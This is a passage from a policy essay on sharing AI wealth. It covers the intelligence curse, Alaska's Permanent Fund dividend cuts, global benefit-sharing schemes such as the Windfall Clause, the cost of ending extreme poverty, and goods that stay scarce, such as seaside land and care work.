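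Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, one autocrat then ruled each for decades, and each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the wealth, child deaths fell from 263 to 109 per thousand, still above the high average for sub-Saharan Africa.

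Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers who faced a credible threat built welfare states, as most of the Gulf monarchies did. The Gulf monarchies show that a government can support its citizens for decades without needing their taxes, so the intelligence curse is not inevitable. But their citizens received these benefits without the power to vote out the ruler, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. Drago and Laine add that rulers with advanced AI could detect nearly every serious threat, and that autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Rulers who had funded welfare because they feared revolt could then stop funding it.

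Norway instead invested its oil revenue in a fund for the whole country, and Norwegians are now among the richest people in the world. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, as it had been since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, therefore finds it hard to say how far other countries could copy it. According to a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti that Drago and Laine cite, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

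That finding is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would start collecting AI revenue with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's. But Norway is a weak test, because about 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and the country still needs people to work. Oil states in general need people too, since they can't run an army or a ministry without human soldiers and officials. Oil will also run out one day, so their rulers have some reason to develop other industries and educate people to work in them. A government that lived on AI revenue would have neither reason to invest in its people.

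The series also cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, where almost three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day even though the country has $24 trillion of untapped minerals. This is weaker evidence, because untapped minerals produce no income and the country has suffered long wars.

### How Alaska's dividend shrank

Alaska has both oil money and free elections. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but lawmakers can spend the investment earnings, which go into a separate account. Since 1982 the state has used some of those earnings to pay each eligible resident an equal dividend each year, and for more than thirty years a formula tied the amount to the fund's returns. Someone who has received every dividend has collected about $54,000, according to Commonwealth North, an Alaskan public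 affairs forum. Residents can lose a payment because of a felony conviction or a long absence.

In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed and lawmakers could not agree how to close a deficit of several billion dollars, Alaska's Governor Bill Walker made the first cut to the state's dividend by vetoing about half of the money for it. Each resident received $1,022 instead of an estimated $2,052, as Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016) reported. Center for Global Development's *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016), published a week after the veto, recalled that supporters had thought the dividend was politically safe because cutting it would anger almost every voter.

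A state senator and two former legislators sued to restore the money, but the state supreme court unanimously upheld the veto in 2017 (Anchorage Daily News, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto*, 2017). Alaska's constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for one purpose, so the dividend competes with schools and all other state spending every year. Hall (2026), in *Alaska's Biggest Fiscal Hurdle*, a presentation by a state legislator, notes that the constitution's 73-word section on the fund doesn't contain the word "dividend". The formula remains in state law, but lawmakers don't have to follow it.

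| Year | What each resident received | What the formula would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,052 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | more than $2,300 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | well over $3,500 |

The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2026 figures come from the Juneau Independent. The newspaper also reported that the 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever when adjusted for inflation.

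The fund did well in the meantime. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts it at $91.9 billion, and the $3.8 billion transfer made up about two-thirds of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they like. According to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), a $1,000 dividend costs about $685 million, which is 18 percent of that transfer. Most of the rest pays for public services. The senate president, Gary Stevens, calls this spending a dividend too, because without it Alaskans would have to pay an income or sales tax (Stone, 2026, *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*).

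Rich Alaskans gain the most from that trade. A $1,000 cut in the dividend takes 5 percent of a $20,000 income and half a percent of a $200,000 income, whereas an income tax would usually take more from the person with the higher income. When Walker ran for governor again in 2026, he proposed permanently replacing the dividend with a single payment of $10,000, according to KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026). That is less than three times what the formula would have paid in 2026 alone.

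Alaska's experience isn't evidence for the intelligence curse, because the state needed its people's work as much as ever when Walker halved the dividend in an ordinary budget fight. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years, so voters still have some influence. People would probably also fight harder for an income they lived on than for a yearly bonus. But ten years after the first cut, residents received only about a third of what the formula would have paid, even though the fund had grown. An AI dividend could shrink in the same way in a healthy democracy if the government also needed the revenue to fund hospitals and avoid taxing the well-off.

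### People who already live without working

Trammell and Ho think the pessimists may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, disabled people and above all the elderly. Governments keep paying pensioners even though pensioners can't strike and few governments need them as soldiers.

Trammell and Ho explain how such payments could continue even if only the rich paid for them. If one rich citizen evades taxes today, the others' taxes fund the courts that make that person pay. Each rich citizen pays partly because the others would fund the same enforcement against them. This arrangement does not require the recipients of the payments to work.

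The arrangement is less secure if a few people own most of the machines. If one of a thousand equal owners refuses to pay, the government loses a tenth of a percent of its revenue, and the other 999 can easily afford to enforce the law. If one of three refuses, the government loses a third of its revenue, and that owner may have his own drones to resist enforcement. The three could also agree to stop paying. Trammell and Ho themselves see why people might want a stronger guarantee than one that depends on wealthy owners enforcing the law against each other.

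Pensioners also have allies that a population without work would lack. Workers vote for pensions because they expect to grow old, and because they would otherwise have to support their parents. Most people also have a reason to support disability benefits, because they know an accident could leave them disabled. Someone who owns a thousand robots wouldn't expect to need a basic income. Workers who support pensions can also back up their votes by striking, or by refusing to pay taxes the government can't do without.

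People without jobs would have more electoral power than pensioners have now, because they would be most of the electorate and no party could win an election while promising to cut their income. The comparison with pensioners therefore holds well while many people still work, and it can hold afterwards wherever elections still decide who governs. It is little help in predicting what would happen if the owners or the security forces stopped accepting election results, because today's pensioners have never had to defend democracy without the support of workers.

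Abundance would make the payments cheaper. An income of $18,000 for everyone would cost a fifth of American GDP today, but only 4 percent if output per person rose fivefold. Owners might pay that out of kindness or to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine agree that great wealth would reduce the harm, but they don't think any level of wealth would end greed or rivalry between states. They worry that a government that spent heavily on its people could fall behind one that put the money into weapons and computing power. At 4 percent of GDP, this would be a small handicap. The greater danger is that people who depended on the payments would have no way to insist that they continue, even if others could easily afford them.

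### What a constitution can protect

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but leaves the dividend to politicians, so several Alaskans want to add the dividend to the constitution. In 2021, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed an amendment that would let lawmakers spend 5 percent of the fund each year and require them to pay half of that in dividends, according to Alaska Public Media's *New proposal from Gov. Dunleavy would put PFD in constitution* (2021). Half of the latest transfer would come to about $2,800 for each recipient. Paying that much would take another $1.2 billion a year from public services, which lawmakers would have to cut or fund with new taxes. Dunleavy wanted to cover the gap temporarily by withdrawing $3 billion from the fund.

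Whether such an amendment protects the dividend depends on its wording. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the 2026 election for governor, once sponsored a version that would have made lawmakers pay dividends by a formula set in ordinary law, which they could then have changed to reduce the dividend. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, argues for writing a fixed share into the constitution. Keithley also warns that merging the fund's two accounts, as Kreiss-Tomkins plans, would let the state spend the protected principal in bad years. If the fund shrank as a result, even a guaranteed share could pay Alaskans less.

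An AI dividend set as a fixed share of revenue would grow with the economy, and the government could keep to the rule in a bad year because the payment would fall with revenue. Politicians could still get round the rule by taxing AI companies less or by denying the payment to more kinds of offender, so it should also cover who qualifies and which revenue counts. Putting the dividend in the constitution would have stopped Walker's veto, but it would not stop a coup. No wording helps if the government ignores the courts, because judges depend on officials and police to carry out their rulings.

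### Shares in people's own names

If people owned shares in AI companies, no legislature would have to approve their income each year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* concludes that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that change who owns computing power and robots, or who receives the income from them, can reduce inequality for long. Governments could give people capital, or pay a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. The paper covers where the money would come from, but not whether politicians would keep either policy.

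Shares are probably harder to take away than a yearly payment. A government can halve a payment by passing a smaller budget, but to take half of everyone's shares it would have to confiscate property, which would alarm rich shareholders as well as poor ones. Their shared interest is the best political argument for individual ownership, though a government could divide them by taxing small shareholders' dividends at a special rate, or by exempting founders from a tax that everyone else pays.

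Companies could also deprive small owners of income without government help. Suppose Denise owns 100 of a company's 100 million shares. If the directors sell another 100 million shares to insiders at a very low price, her stake halves. The directors could also stop paying dividends and reinvest all the profits for decades, which would leave her with valuable shares but nothing to live on unless she sold some. The law protects small shareholders against some of this, so their income would depend on the courts enforcing it.

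### Control over the machines

Laws and property rights lose their force if one side has all the weapons. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was more plentiful, and once whole armies could carry iron weapons, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine want inventors to favour technology that spreads power, including AI tools that help ordinary people earn a living. Such tools could keep governments dependent on their citizens for longer, but this effect would end if AI became able to do the same work without the person.

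Kill switches that let citizens shut down machines they own are meant to restore ordinary people's power directly. If a government cut the basic income, people could turn off the robots that supplied it with goods and revenue. Trammell and Ho note that people would not get this kind of control by default or for free.

Giving each person a switch that stops some of the machines could fail to protect the payments. One person's switch would stop too few machines for anyone to notice, so millions of people would have to act together. AI surveillance could identify the organisers before they acted. A hacker might shut down everything at once. If the machines grew food or ran hospitals, the people who switched them off would be among the first to suffer. Owners could also build new machines without switches, just as employers have moved factories to places without unions.

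A switch is also useful only if it works when its owner needs it. Few people could check a robot's software, so most would have to trust whoever installed it. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might be able to set up such a system more cheaply or quickly than millions of small shareholders could. But a government that installed the switches could also keep a way to override them.

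## Would people in poorer countries get a share?

A national scheme pays only the people its government chooses to include. Suppose an American company uses AI to replace Denise, its bookkeeper in the United States, and Maricel, who answers its phones from Manila. Congress could tax the company's extra profit and pay Denise $18,000 a year. But Maricel can't vote for Congress, and the Philippine government can't easily tax a profit that the company records elsewhere.

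### Where the income goes

American companies design most of the chips that run AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. At the valuation Senator Sanders's office uses, the AI companies his bill would cover are worth about $14 trillion. Congress could order them to issue new shares to the public, but the parliament of a poorer country such as Kenya could not.

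In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova cites a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion of that would go to the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) outside China. These countries have about two-thirds of the world's people but would receive 11 percent of the gain. PwC made the forecast in 2017, so the total deserves little trust, but the uneven split is consistent with where the leading AI companies have grown since.

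Poorer countries will get some of the benefit through cheap services. A farmer with a phone can ask a chatbot about a sick goat for almost nothing. But *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that two billion people have no internet access. Free advice also doesn't replace the income of people who lose their jobs.

Many developing countries grew by selling cheap labour to rich ones, and AI could take that work away. Suppose a clerk costs $40,000 a year in Ohio and $8,000 in Manila, so a company moves the job to Manila. If AI can do it for $5,000, the Manila clerk loses the job too, unless they accept less than $5,000. Yelizarova expects that robots could also replace factory workers, and companies would then bring production home. AGI without robots would threaten call centres sooner than clothing factories. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph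 Stiglitz, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, warned in 2021 that automation could reverse half a century of gains from joining the world economy.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that $304 billion a year would reduce the share of humanity in extreme poverty to 1 percent. The World Bank puts world GDP in 2023 at $107 trillion, so the cost as a share of world GDP is

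$304 billion / $107,000 billion = 0.28%

In 2024, about 8 percent of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, defined here as living on less than $2.15 a day in 2017 dollars, adjusted for local prices.

If governments knew exactly how far each household fell below the poverty line, they could raise every household to it for 0.08 percent of world GDP. But surveys typically reach at most one person in 10,000, and if payments depended on the answers, people would have a reason to understate what they consume. The economists therefore predicted each household's poverty from things that officials can check, such as building materials. They used surveys from 34 countries, where 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people live, to work out how much to pay each kind of household. Some money would still go to people who are not poor, so the programme in those countries would cost about four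 times as much as it would with perfect information.

| Yearly amount | US dollars | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Filling every poverty gap, with perfect information | about $86 billion | 0.08% |
| Foreign aid from OECD countries in 2023 | $223 billion | 0.21% |
| Reducing extreme poverty to 1% with realistic information | $304 billion | 0.28% |
| Basic income at the poverty line for everyone in the 34 countries | about $1.1 trillion | 1.0% |
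| World spending on alcoholic drinks | $2.4 trillion | 2.2% |

Sanders's fund might pay Americans $350 billion a year. The same money could end most extreme poverty worldwide, with $46 billion left over each year. Paying everyone in the 34 countries a basic income at the poverty line would cost five times as much as targeted payments there. But if world output rose fivefold, the basic income would take only a fifth of a percent of world GDP.

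However, $2.15 a day is enough to survive on but leaves very little choice. Using the World Bank's newer line of $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars, raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 percent. Giving everyone on Earth an income like Denise's is currently impossible, because world GDP is about $13,000 per person. A fifth of world GDP, divided equally, would pay each person about $2,600 a year.

Most of the poorest countries couldn't fund even the smaller programme themselves. It would cost an average of 16 percent of GDP in the 34 countries, where foreign aid averages 7 percent. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) describes calculations by Hoy and Sumner in which each country taxes all income above $10 a day at 50 percent. That would end only 52 percent of extreme poverty. Countries with GDP per person below $2,000, in 2011 dollars adjusted for local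 prices, could not end it at any lower rate because too few people there earn more than $10 a day.

### Pledges, dividends and direct cash

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three things that rich countries could share: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and money. Some forms of sharing raise security concerns. For example, a government could use donated chips for surveillance. Money paid directly to households carries less of that risk.

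#### The Windfall Clause

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. An AI company would sign a contract promising to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a threshold such as 1 percent of world GDP. That is now about $1.07 trillion, more profit than any company has ever made in a year, so signing would cost a company nothing unless its profits grew that large.

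A company that pledged a fifth of its profits above that threshold and then earned $1.6 trillion would owe about $106 billion a year, roughly a third of the cost of ending extreme poverty. But two companies that made the same pledge and earned $1 trillion each would owe nothing, even though their combined profits were higher. Yelizarova adds that companies can hide profits, move them or reinvest them to stay below the threshold. Much of the money may also go to chipmakers, cloud providers and ordinary businesses that replace their workers, none of which would have signed the pledge.

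#### A global dividend

An essay by Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes paying everyone in the world a regular dividend from something like a global sovereign wealth fund. Payments would start with the poorest communities and expand as the fund grew. That order makes sense while the fund is small, because $304 billion divided among everyone on Earth would come to less than $40 each.

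She suggests several ways to raise the money, and each has a weakness. The fund could own shares in AI companies, which would be harder for the companies to evade than a pledge of profits, but it would have to acquire the shares early and guess which companies would succeed. AI providers could require customers to pay into the fund if those customers replace much of their workforce, but a provider that dropped this condition would attract customers from the others. Governments could also contribute part of their taxes on AI or capital, but their voters would have to agree to send the money abroad.

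Yelizarova also wants each person to have a legal right to a share. She points to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from a fund built on casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, whereas Alaska's lawmakers can cut their state's dividend. A global fund would need a court that could enforce the same right against governments and companies, and no existing court has that power.

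People who can sell a right might not keep it for long. When Russia privatised its industries after the fall of the Soviet Union, it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and didn't know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became enormously rich. Czechoslovakia also used vouchers, with better results, which Yelizarova credits to public education and a more stable economy. Limits on selling, like those in universal basic capital, could prevent what happened in Russia.

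#### Cash through a charity

Direct cash payments require the fewest new institutions. At an Asterisk magazine panel in October 2025, Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, argued that people debating AI focus too much on American jobs. About 800 million people already live in extreme poverty, and helping them doesn't require forecasting what AI will do. GiveDirectly now favours large one-time payments, partly because people who received them in its Kenyan trial invested the money. Another advantage is that donors can't cancel a one-time payment later.

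The journalist Kelsey Piper told the panel that watching the United States dismantle its aid agency, USAID, that spring had made her fear a world where most people relied on continuing transfers. GiveDirectly's Caitlin Tulloch replied that aid had shrunk but not disappeared, because both parties supported it and many people had a say in it. She thought payments from private companies would be easier to stop.

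#### The Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, has paid a national basic income since late 2025. Resident citizens receive about $200 every three months from a trust fund that the United States helped build under an agreement between the two countries. The payments come to about $800 per person a year, or roughly $32 million in total. A fund earning a 5 percent return would need $640 million to cover them, or $16,000 per person.

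This is a working example of money from a rich country reaching individuals in a poorer one through a trust fund. But the United States had unusual reasons to contribute. It tested nuclear weapons on the islands in the 1940s and 1950s, and it still uses a missile range there. Most poor countries have no similar claim on a rich country and nothing comparable to bargain with. The sums are also tiny by world standards. At the same rate of return, a fund to end extreme poverty everywhere would have to hold about $6 trillion.

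### Do people have a claim on gains made abroad?

The DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started for essays about AGI, has published *The case for global benefit from AI* (2026). It says its essays do not represent Google's official view. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue at length that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, wherever it comes from. (Gabriel works at Google DeepMind.)

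Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights is the hardest to reject. People have a right to food, basic health care and education, and if their own government can't provide these, the duty passes to others who can. This would justify ending extreme poverty. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met, so the argument wouldn't support a global dividend in a world without severe poverty.

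Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also argue from beneficence, the duty to do good. Someone who can help others enormously with little sacrifice ought to do so, and this duty still applies once those others are out of poverty. Critics reply that building advanced AI is extremely expensive, so sharing the proceeds is a significant sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would judge the sacrifice relative to the good it does. By that standard, even a very large contribution could count as small if it did enough good, so some philosophers think the size of the sacrifice must matter in its own right.

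One argument for giving people in poorer countries a share is that it would be fairer. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child has done anything to deserve the difference. Many people agree that this is unfair but deny that they must correct unfairness they didn't cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought it was wrong to force them to.

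The argument from knowledge, which the AI Pledge for Humanity also makes, is meant to answer Nozick by showing that AI companies owe a debt for the research and public data they used. Nozick also argued that people don't have to pay for benefits they receive passively, but AI companies gathered the data deliberately and sell what they made from it. The weakness is that those who contributed most seem to be owed most, and a subsistence farmer who has never been online wrote none of the training data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so sharing widely is the best practical way to pay the debt. They add that if humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common, the farmer is also owed something for the minerals in the chips.

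People disagree most sharply about whether economic justice applies between countries at all. John Rawls applied his principles of fair distribution to the basic institutions of a single society, whose members live under the same laws and cooperate with one another. On this view, Denise has a claim on American profits that Maricel lacks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that world trade also has binding rules, which people like Maricel can't opt out of. Treating Maricel differently from Denise is especially hard to defend because they worked for the same company. Denying a claim to someone who has had no dealings with the company is easier to defend.

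Even if all five arguments succeed, they don't establish how much anyone is owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may keep a larger share of the benefits, just not all of them. They also accept that selling a technology widely at affordable prices can sometimes be enough, though they doubt that markets alone would be enough for AI. An AI company could therefore agree with them in principle and claim that its cheap chatbot is Maricel's share. The case for spending 0.28 percent of world GDP on the poorest people is much stronger than the case for an equal dividend, because it doesn't depend on who invented what.

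### Enforcement, corruption and migration

There is no world government to tax AI companies, and each rich country would be better off if the others paid. Voters may be more willing to pay than this suggests. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports a 2026 survey by the economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone, in which 71 percent of respondents in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5 percent of GDP directly to people in poor ones. Yet aid has fallen sharply since 2023, so support in a survey evidently doesn't mean that people will base their votes on the issue.

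Poorer countries could raise some money without anyone's permission by putting a token tax on the AI their residents use, but the countries with the greatest need would collect the least. If a country's residents spent $100 million a year on AI, for example, a 20 percent tax would raise at most $20 million.

Corruption is a stronger objection to paying governments than to paying people. A ruler who receives AI money from abroad could neglect the population, as Equatorial Guinea's rulers did with oil revenue. Payments straight to households avoid the treasury and cost little to deliver. Registering a household usually costs $1 to $3, and payment fees run from almost nothing to about 3 percent. Local officials could still demand bribes to add people to the list. Paying everyone in a poor region the same amount would leave officials less to decide, but targeting by region alone costs 45 percent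 more than using details about each household. If thieves took a fifth of all the money, donors would have to spend $380 billion (0.36 percent of world GDP) instead of $304 billion. That theft would be a serious injustice, but the programme would still be affordable.

Large inflows can also hurt a country's exporters. Donors have to buy the local currency before households can spend it, which pushes up its value and makes the country's exports more expensive abroad. The effect is smaller if people spend much of the money on imports. But payments worth 16 percent of GDP could damage the export industries that AI was already threatening.

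Generous national dividends would probably make borders harder to cross. Today a migrant with a job pays taxes and does work that an employer needs. If machines did nearly all the work, an extra resident would mainly be another person to pay $18,000 a year, and existing citizens would have a financial reason to keep newcomers out. People abroad would have more reason to come, since moving would entitle them to an income that no job at home could match. A country could make newcomers wait years for the dividend, but until then they would have no payment and little chance of work. Sending money abroad would give people there more reason to stay, though at first it could increase migration by helping people who already wanted to leave pay for the journey.

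## What would stay scarce in a very rich society?

A payment of $18,000 a year widens people's choices only as far as it buys what they want. Machines could make clothes, software and medical advice much cheaper, but they can't create a second seafront in a town or a second winner in a race. Even if GDP per person rose tenfold, some things could be as hard to afford as before, or harder.

### Positional goods

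A positional good is one whose value depends on others having less of it, such as high status or the best location. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why growth often disappoints people. Once most people have enough food, clothing and shelter, they start to want things only the rich had before, such as a house by the sea or a senior job, and more production can't supply these to everyone.

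In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) argues that Hirsch used the term broadly, to mean any scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. For example, nobody can paint another Rembrandt. A status symbol no longer signals status when everyone owns one, and a quiet beach is no longer quiet when thousands of people visit.

A good that stays scarce gets crowded if anyone may use it, and goes to the highest bidders if its owners can keep people out. When more people apply for senior jobs, employers ask for longer qualifications, so applicants spend extra years studying for the same number of posts.

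Suppose 100 households each want to rent one of ten seaside plots. The poorest has an income of $2,000 a year, the next $4,000, and so on up to $200,000. Every household would pay up to a fifth of its income for a plot. The ten richest households get the plots for about $36,000 a year each, because that is the most the eleventh-richest would offer.

| | Yearly price of a plot | Who gets the plots | Price as a share of a middle household's income |
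|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $36,000 | The ten richest | 36% |
| Every income doubles | $72,000 | The same ten | 36% |
| A 20% income tax pays for an equal basic income | $32,800 | The same ten | 33% |
| The richest 20 incomes rise tenfold and the rest double | $360,000 | The same ten | 180% |

When every income doubles, every bid doubles too, so the price rises and the same households get the plots. The other ninety households gain because they can buy twice as much of everything else, but they are no closer to living by the sea. The basic income makes the plots slightly cheaper, because the households that compete for them pay more in tax than they receive. It doesn't change who gets the plots, since the order of incomes stays the same. The last row is a concern if the owners of AI receive most of the gains, because a middle household could then have twice its old income and find that a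 plot costs more than all of it.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but finds Hirsch unnecessarily pessimistic. Status may be less limited than land. Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, points out that people don't all have to compete in a single ranking. In a town with a choir, a chess club and a football league, several people can be at the top of something. This works better for people who care what their own circle thinks of them than for people who want to be famous.

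### How much of a basic income would landlords take?

Everyone needs somewhere to live, so critics of basic income fear that landlords will respond by raising rents. Suppose tenants spend 30 percent of any extra income on housing. A payment of $18,000 adds $5,400 to what each of them will offer for a home. If nobody can build more homes, rents rise until landlords collect the whole $5,400. The tenants still have $12,600 more to spend on other things, but their housing is no better. If builders can easily add homes, most of the $5,400 buys more space or better flats.

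These figures assume that the payment is all extra income. In *Will Basic Income Cause Rent to Increase?*, Widerquist replies that a tax-funded basic income raises some people's incomes and lowers others'. Rents would tend to rise where poorer people live and fall where richer people live. Widerquist, who supports basic income, still expects landlords to capture part of it.

No country has paid a basic income large enough to show how much of it would go to landlords, so the closest evidence comes from minimum wage increases, which also raise poor tenants' incomes. *From Workplace to Residence* (Borg, Gentile Passaro and Hermo, 2022) estimates that American landlords take 9 to 11 cents of each extra dollar. At that rate they would take about $1,800 of an $18,000 payment. *Do Landlords Respond to Wage Policy?* (Bowdle, 2025) compares apartment buildings within the same American metropolitan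 areas and finds an even smaller effect, with a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage raising rents by 0.3 percent over two months before the increase faded. But *Minimum Wages and Housing Rents* (Yamagishi, 2021) finds that a 10 percent rise in Japan raised rents for low-quality housing by 2.5 to 4.5 percent.

Landlords gain much more from subsidies that tenants can spend only on rent. When American housing authorities raised the maximum rent that a voucher would cover by $1, rents rose by 46 cents over six years while the quality of the homes and neighbourhoods rose by only 5 cents' worth, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. Below the maximum, the authority pays for any increase, so the tenant has no reason to look for somewhere cheaper, whereas someone with a basic income keeps whatever she saves on rent.

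We can learn less about housing from studies of cash payments. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied payments of about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The money was worth over 15 percent of the local economy and prices hardly rose, but Kenyan villages don't have the housing shortages of London or San Francisco. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found hints that Alaska's dividend raised prices, but no group of other states matched Alaska well enough for a firm answer.

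Landlords would probably take about a tenth of a basic income through higher rents in an ordinary American city, and far more in a town that allows no new building. These estimates are based on modest rises in the minimum wage, though, and a large payment to every tenant at once could push rents up further. On the other hand, people living on a basic income could move from an expensive city to a cheap one, while minimum-wage workers have to live near their jobs. If AI ended most commuting, rents might fall near offices and rise in beautiful places.

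### Sharing scarce places

A land tax would pay the households that miss out on living by the sea, though it wouldn't make room for any of them there. If the government collected the full $36,000 for each of the ten plots and divided the money equally, each of the 100 households would receive $3,600. If incomes and rents doubled, so would the payment. Widerquist adds that a tax on land but not on buildings discourages owners from leaving plots empty while they wait for the price to rise.

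In textbook theory, the tax would lower house prices and current owners would bear the whole loss, but the evidence from Denmark is mixed. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that this happened, while *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding, 2024) found no effect on house prices. If the second paper is right, later buyers pay full price for the house and then pay the tax as well.

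Building more homes reduces the shortage itself. Suppose a flat costs $300,000, with $200,000 for construction and $100,000 for land. If robots made construction almost free, the price would fall to about $100,000, the cost of the land. Putting twice as many flats on the same land would then halve the cost of each. That works well in most of a city. On the seafront, ten tall towers could house all 100 households, but it would no longer be the quiet place they wanted.

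Economists usually blame high house prices on rules that prevent building, but *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) challenges this view. Between 2000 and 2020, the same income growth came with the same growth in house prices in American cities, whether economists consider building there easy or hard. Louie and colleagues conclude that relaxing the rules may not make housing more affordable. The economist Furth disputes their methods, and even on their account, more homes would lower prices if building became much cheaper. NMHC's *Wage Growth Outpaces Rents as New Supply Pushes Down Costs* reports that American wages have risen faster than rents over the past six years, and credits new supply. NMHC represents apartment owners and developers, who benefit when cities let them build.

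A lottery would give each of the 100 households a one-in-ten chance of a plot, whatever its income. If winners could sublet, most would rent their plots to the rich for $36,000 a year, so the lottery would in effect hand out money. If they couldn't, some plots would go to people who don't much like the sea. Taking turns might be better. Every household could have about five weeks by the water each year, though nobody could make a permanent home there.

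Virtual reality might also help, since a fixed supply matters only when there is no good substitute. A convincing headset could satisfy someone who wants to look at the waves while she works, but not someone who wants to raise children near their grandparents or to own a seafront house because few other people have one.

### Why care gets dearer as goods get cheaper

Some services stay expensive because they take as much human time as ever. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after the American economist William Baumol, who described it. Suppose factory workers and carers both earn $20 an hour, and an hour's factory work produces one lamp. Better machines let each worker make ten lamps an hour, and factory pay rises to $40. Care homes now have to pay about $40 too, or their staff will leave for the factory. The labour in a lamp now costs $4 instead of $20, while an hour of care costs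 about twice as much as before.

If the price of care doubles, someone whose wage has also doubled can still afford as much of it, but someone on a fixed payment can afford only half as much. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, AI raises the pay of builders, carers and other workers outside offices by about a third, so a fixed $18,000 would buy a quarter less of their time. Even a basic income that rose with average prices could fall behind the price of care, because cheaper software and appliances would hold the average down.

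This problem could mainly be limited to the transition. The cost of care rises because carers could earn more elsewhere. If machines took over nearly all other jobs, most carers would have no better-paid work to move to. People with free time could also look after their own relatives. Robots might do some of the lifting and washing, though not every patient would want them to.

### What keeps its value when machines make most things

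Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks expensive human services could be good for workers. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent now. People eat more than they did then, but they have spent most of their new wealth on other things. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to cause a similar shift away from manufactured goods and routine services. Spending would move to what Imas calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human being's involvement.

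Serving coffee is an example of work that customers may prefer a person to do. Starbucks could easily automate it and tried to run its cafés with fewer people, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Imas also counts teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as such work, and estimates that it now employs nearly 50 million Americans.

Experiments suggest that exclusivity accounts for some of the value of human work. In one by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In another, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a person but only 21 percent to one made by AI, seemingly because people felt that AI could always make another.

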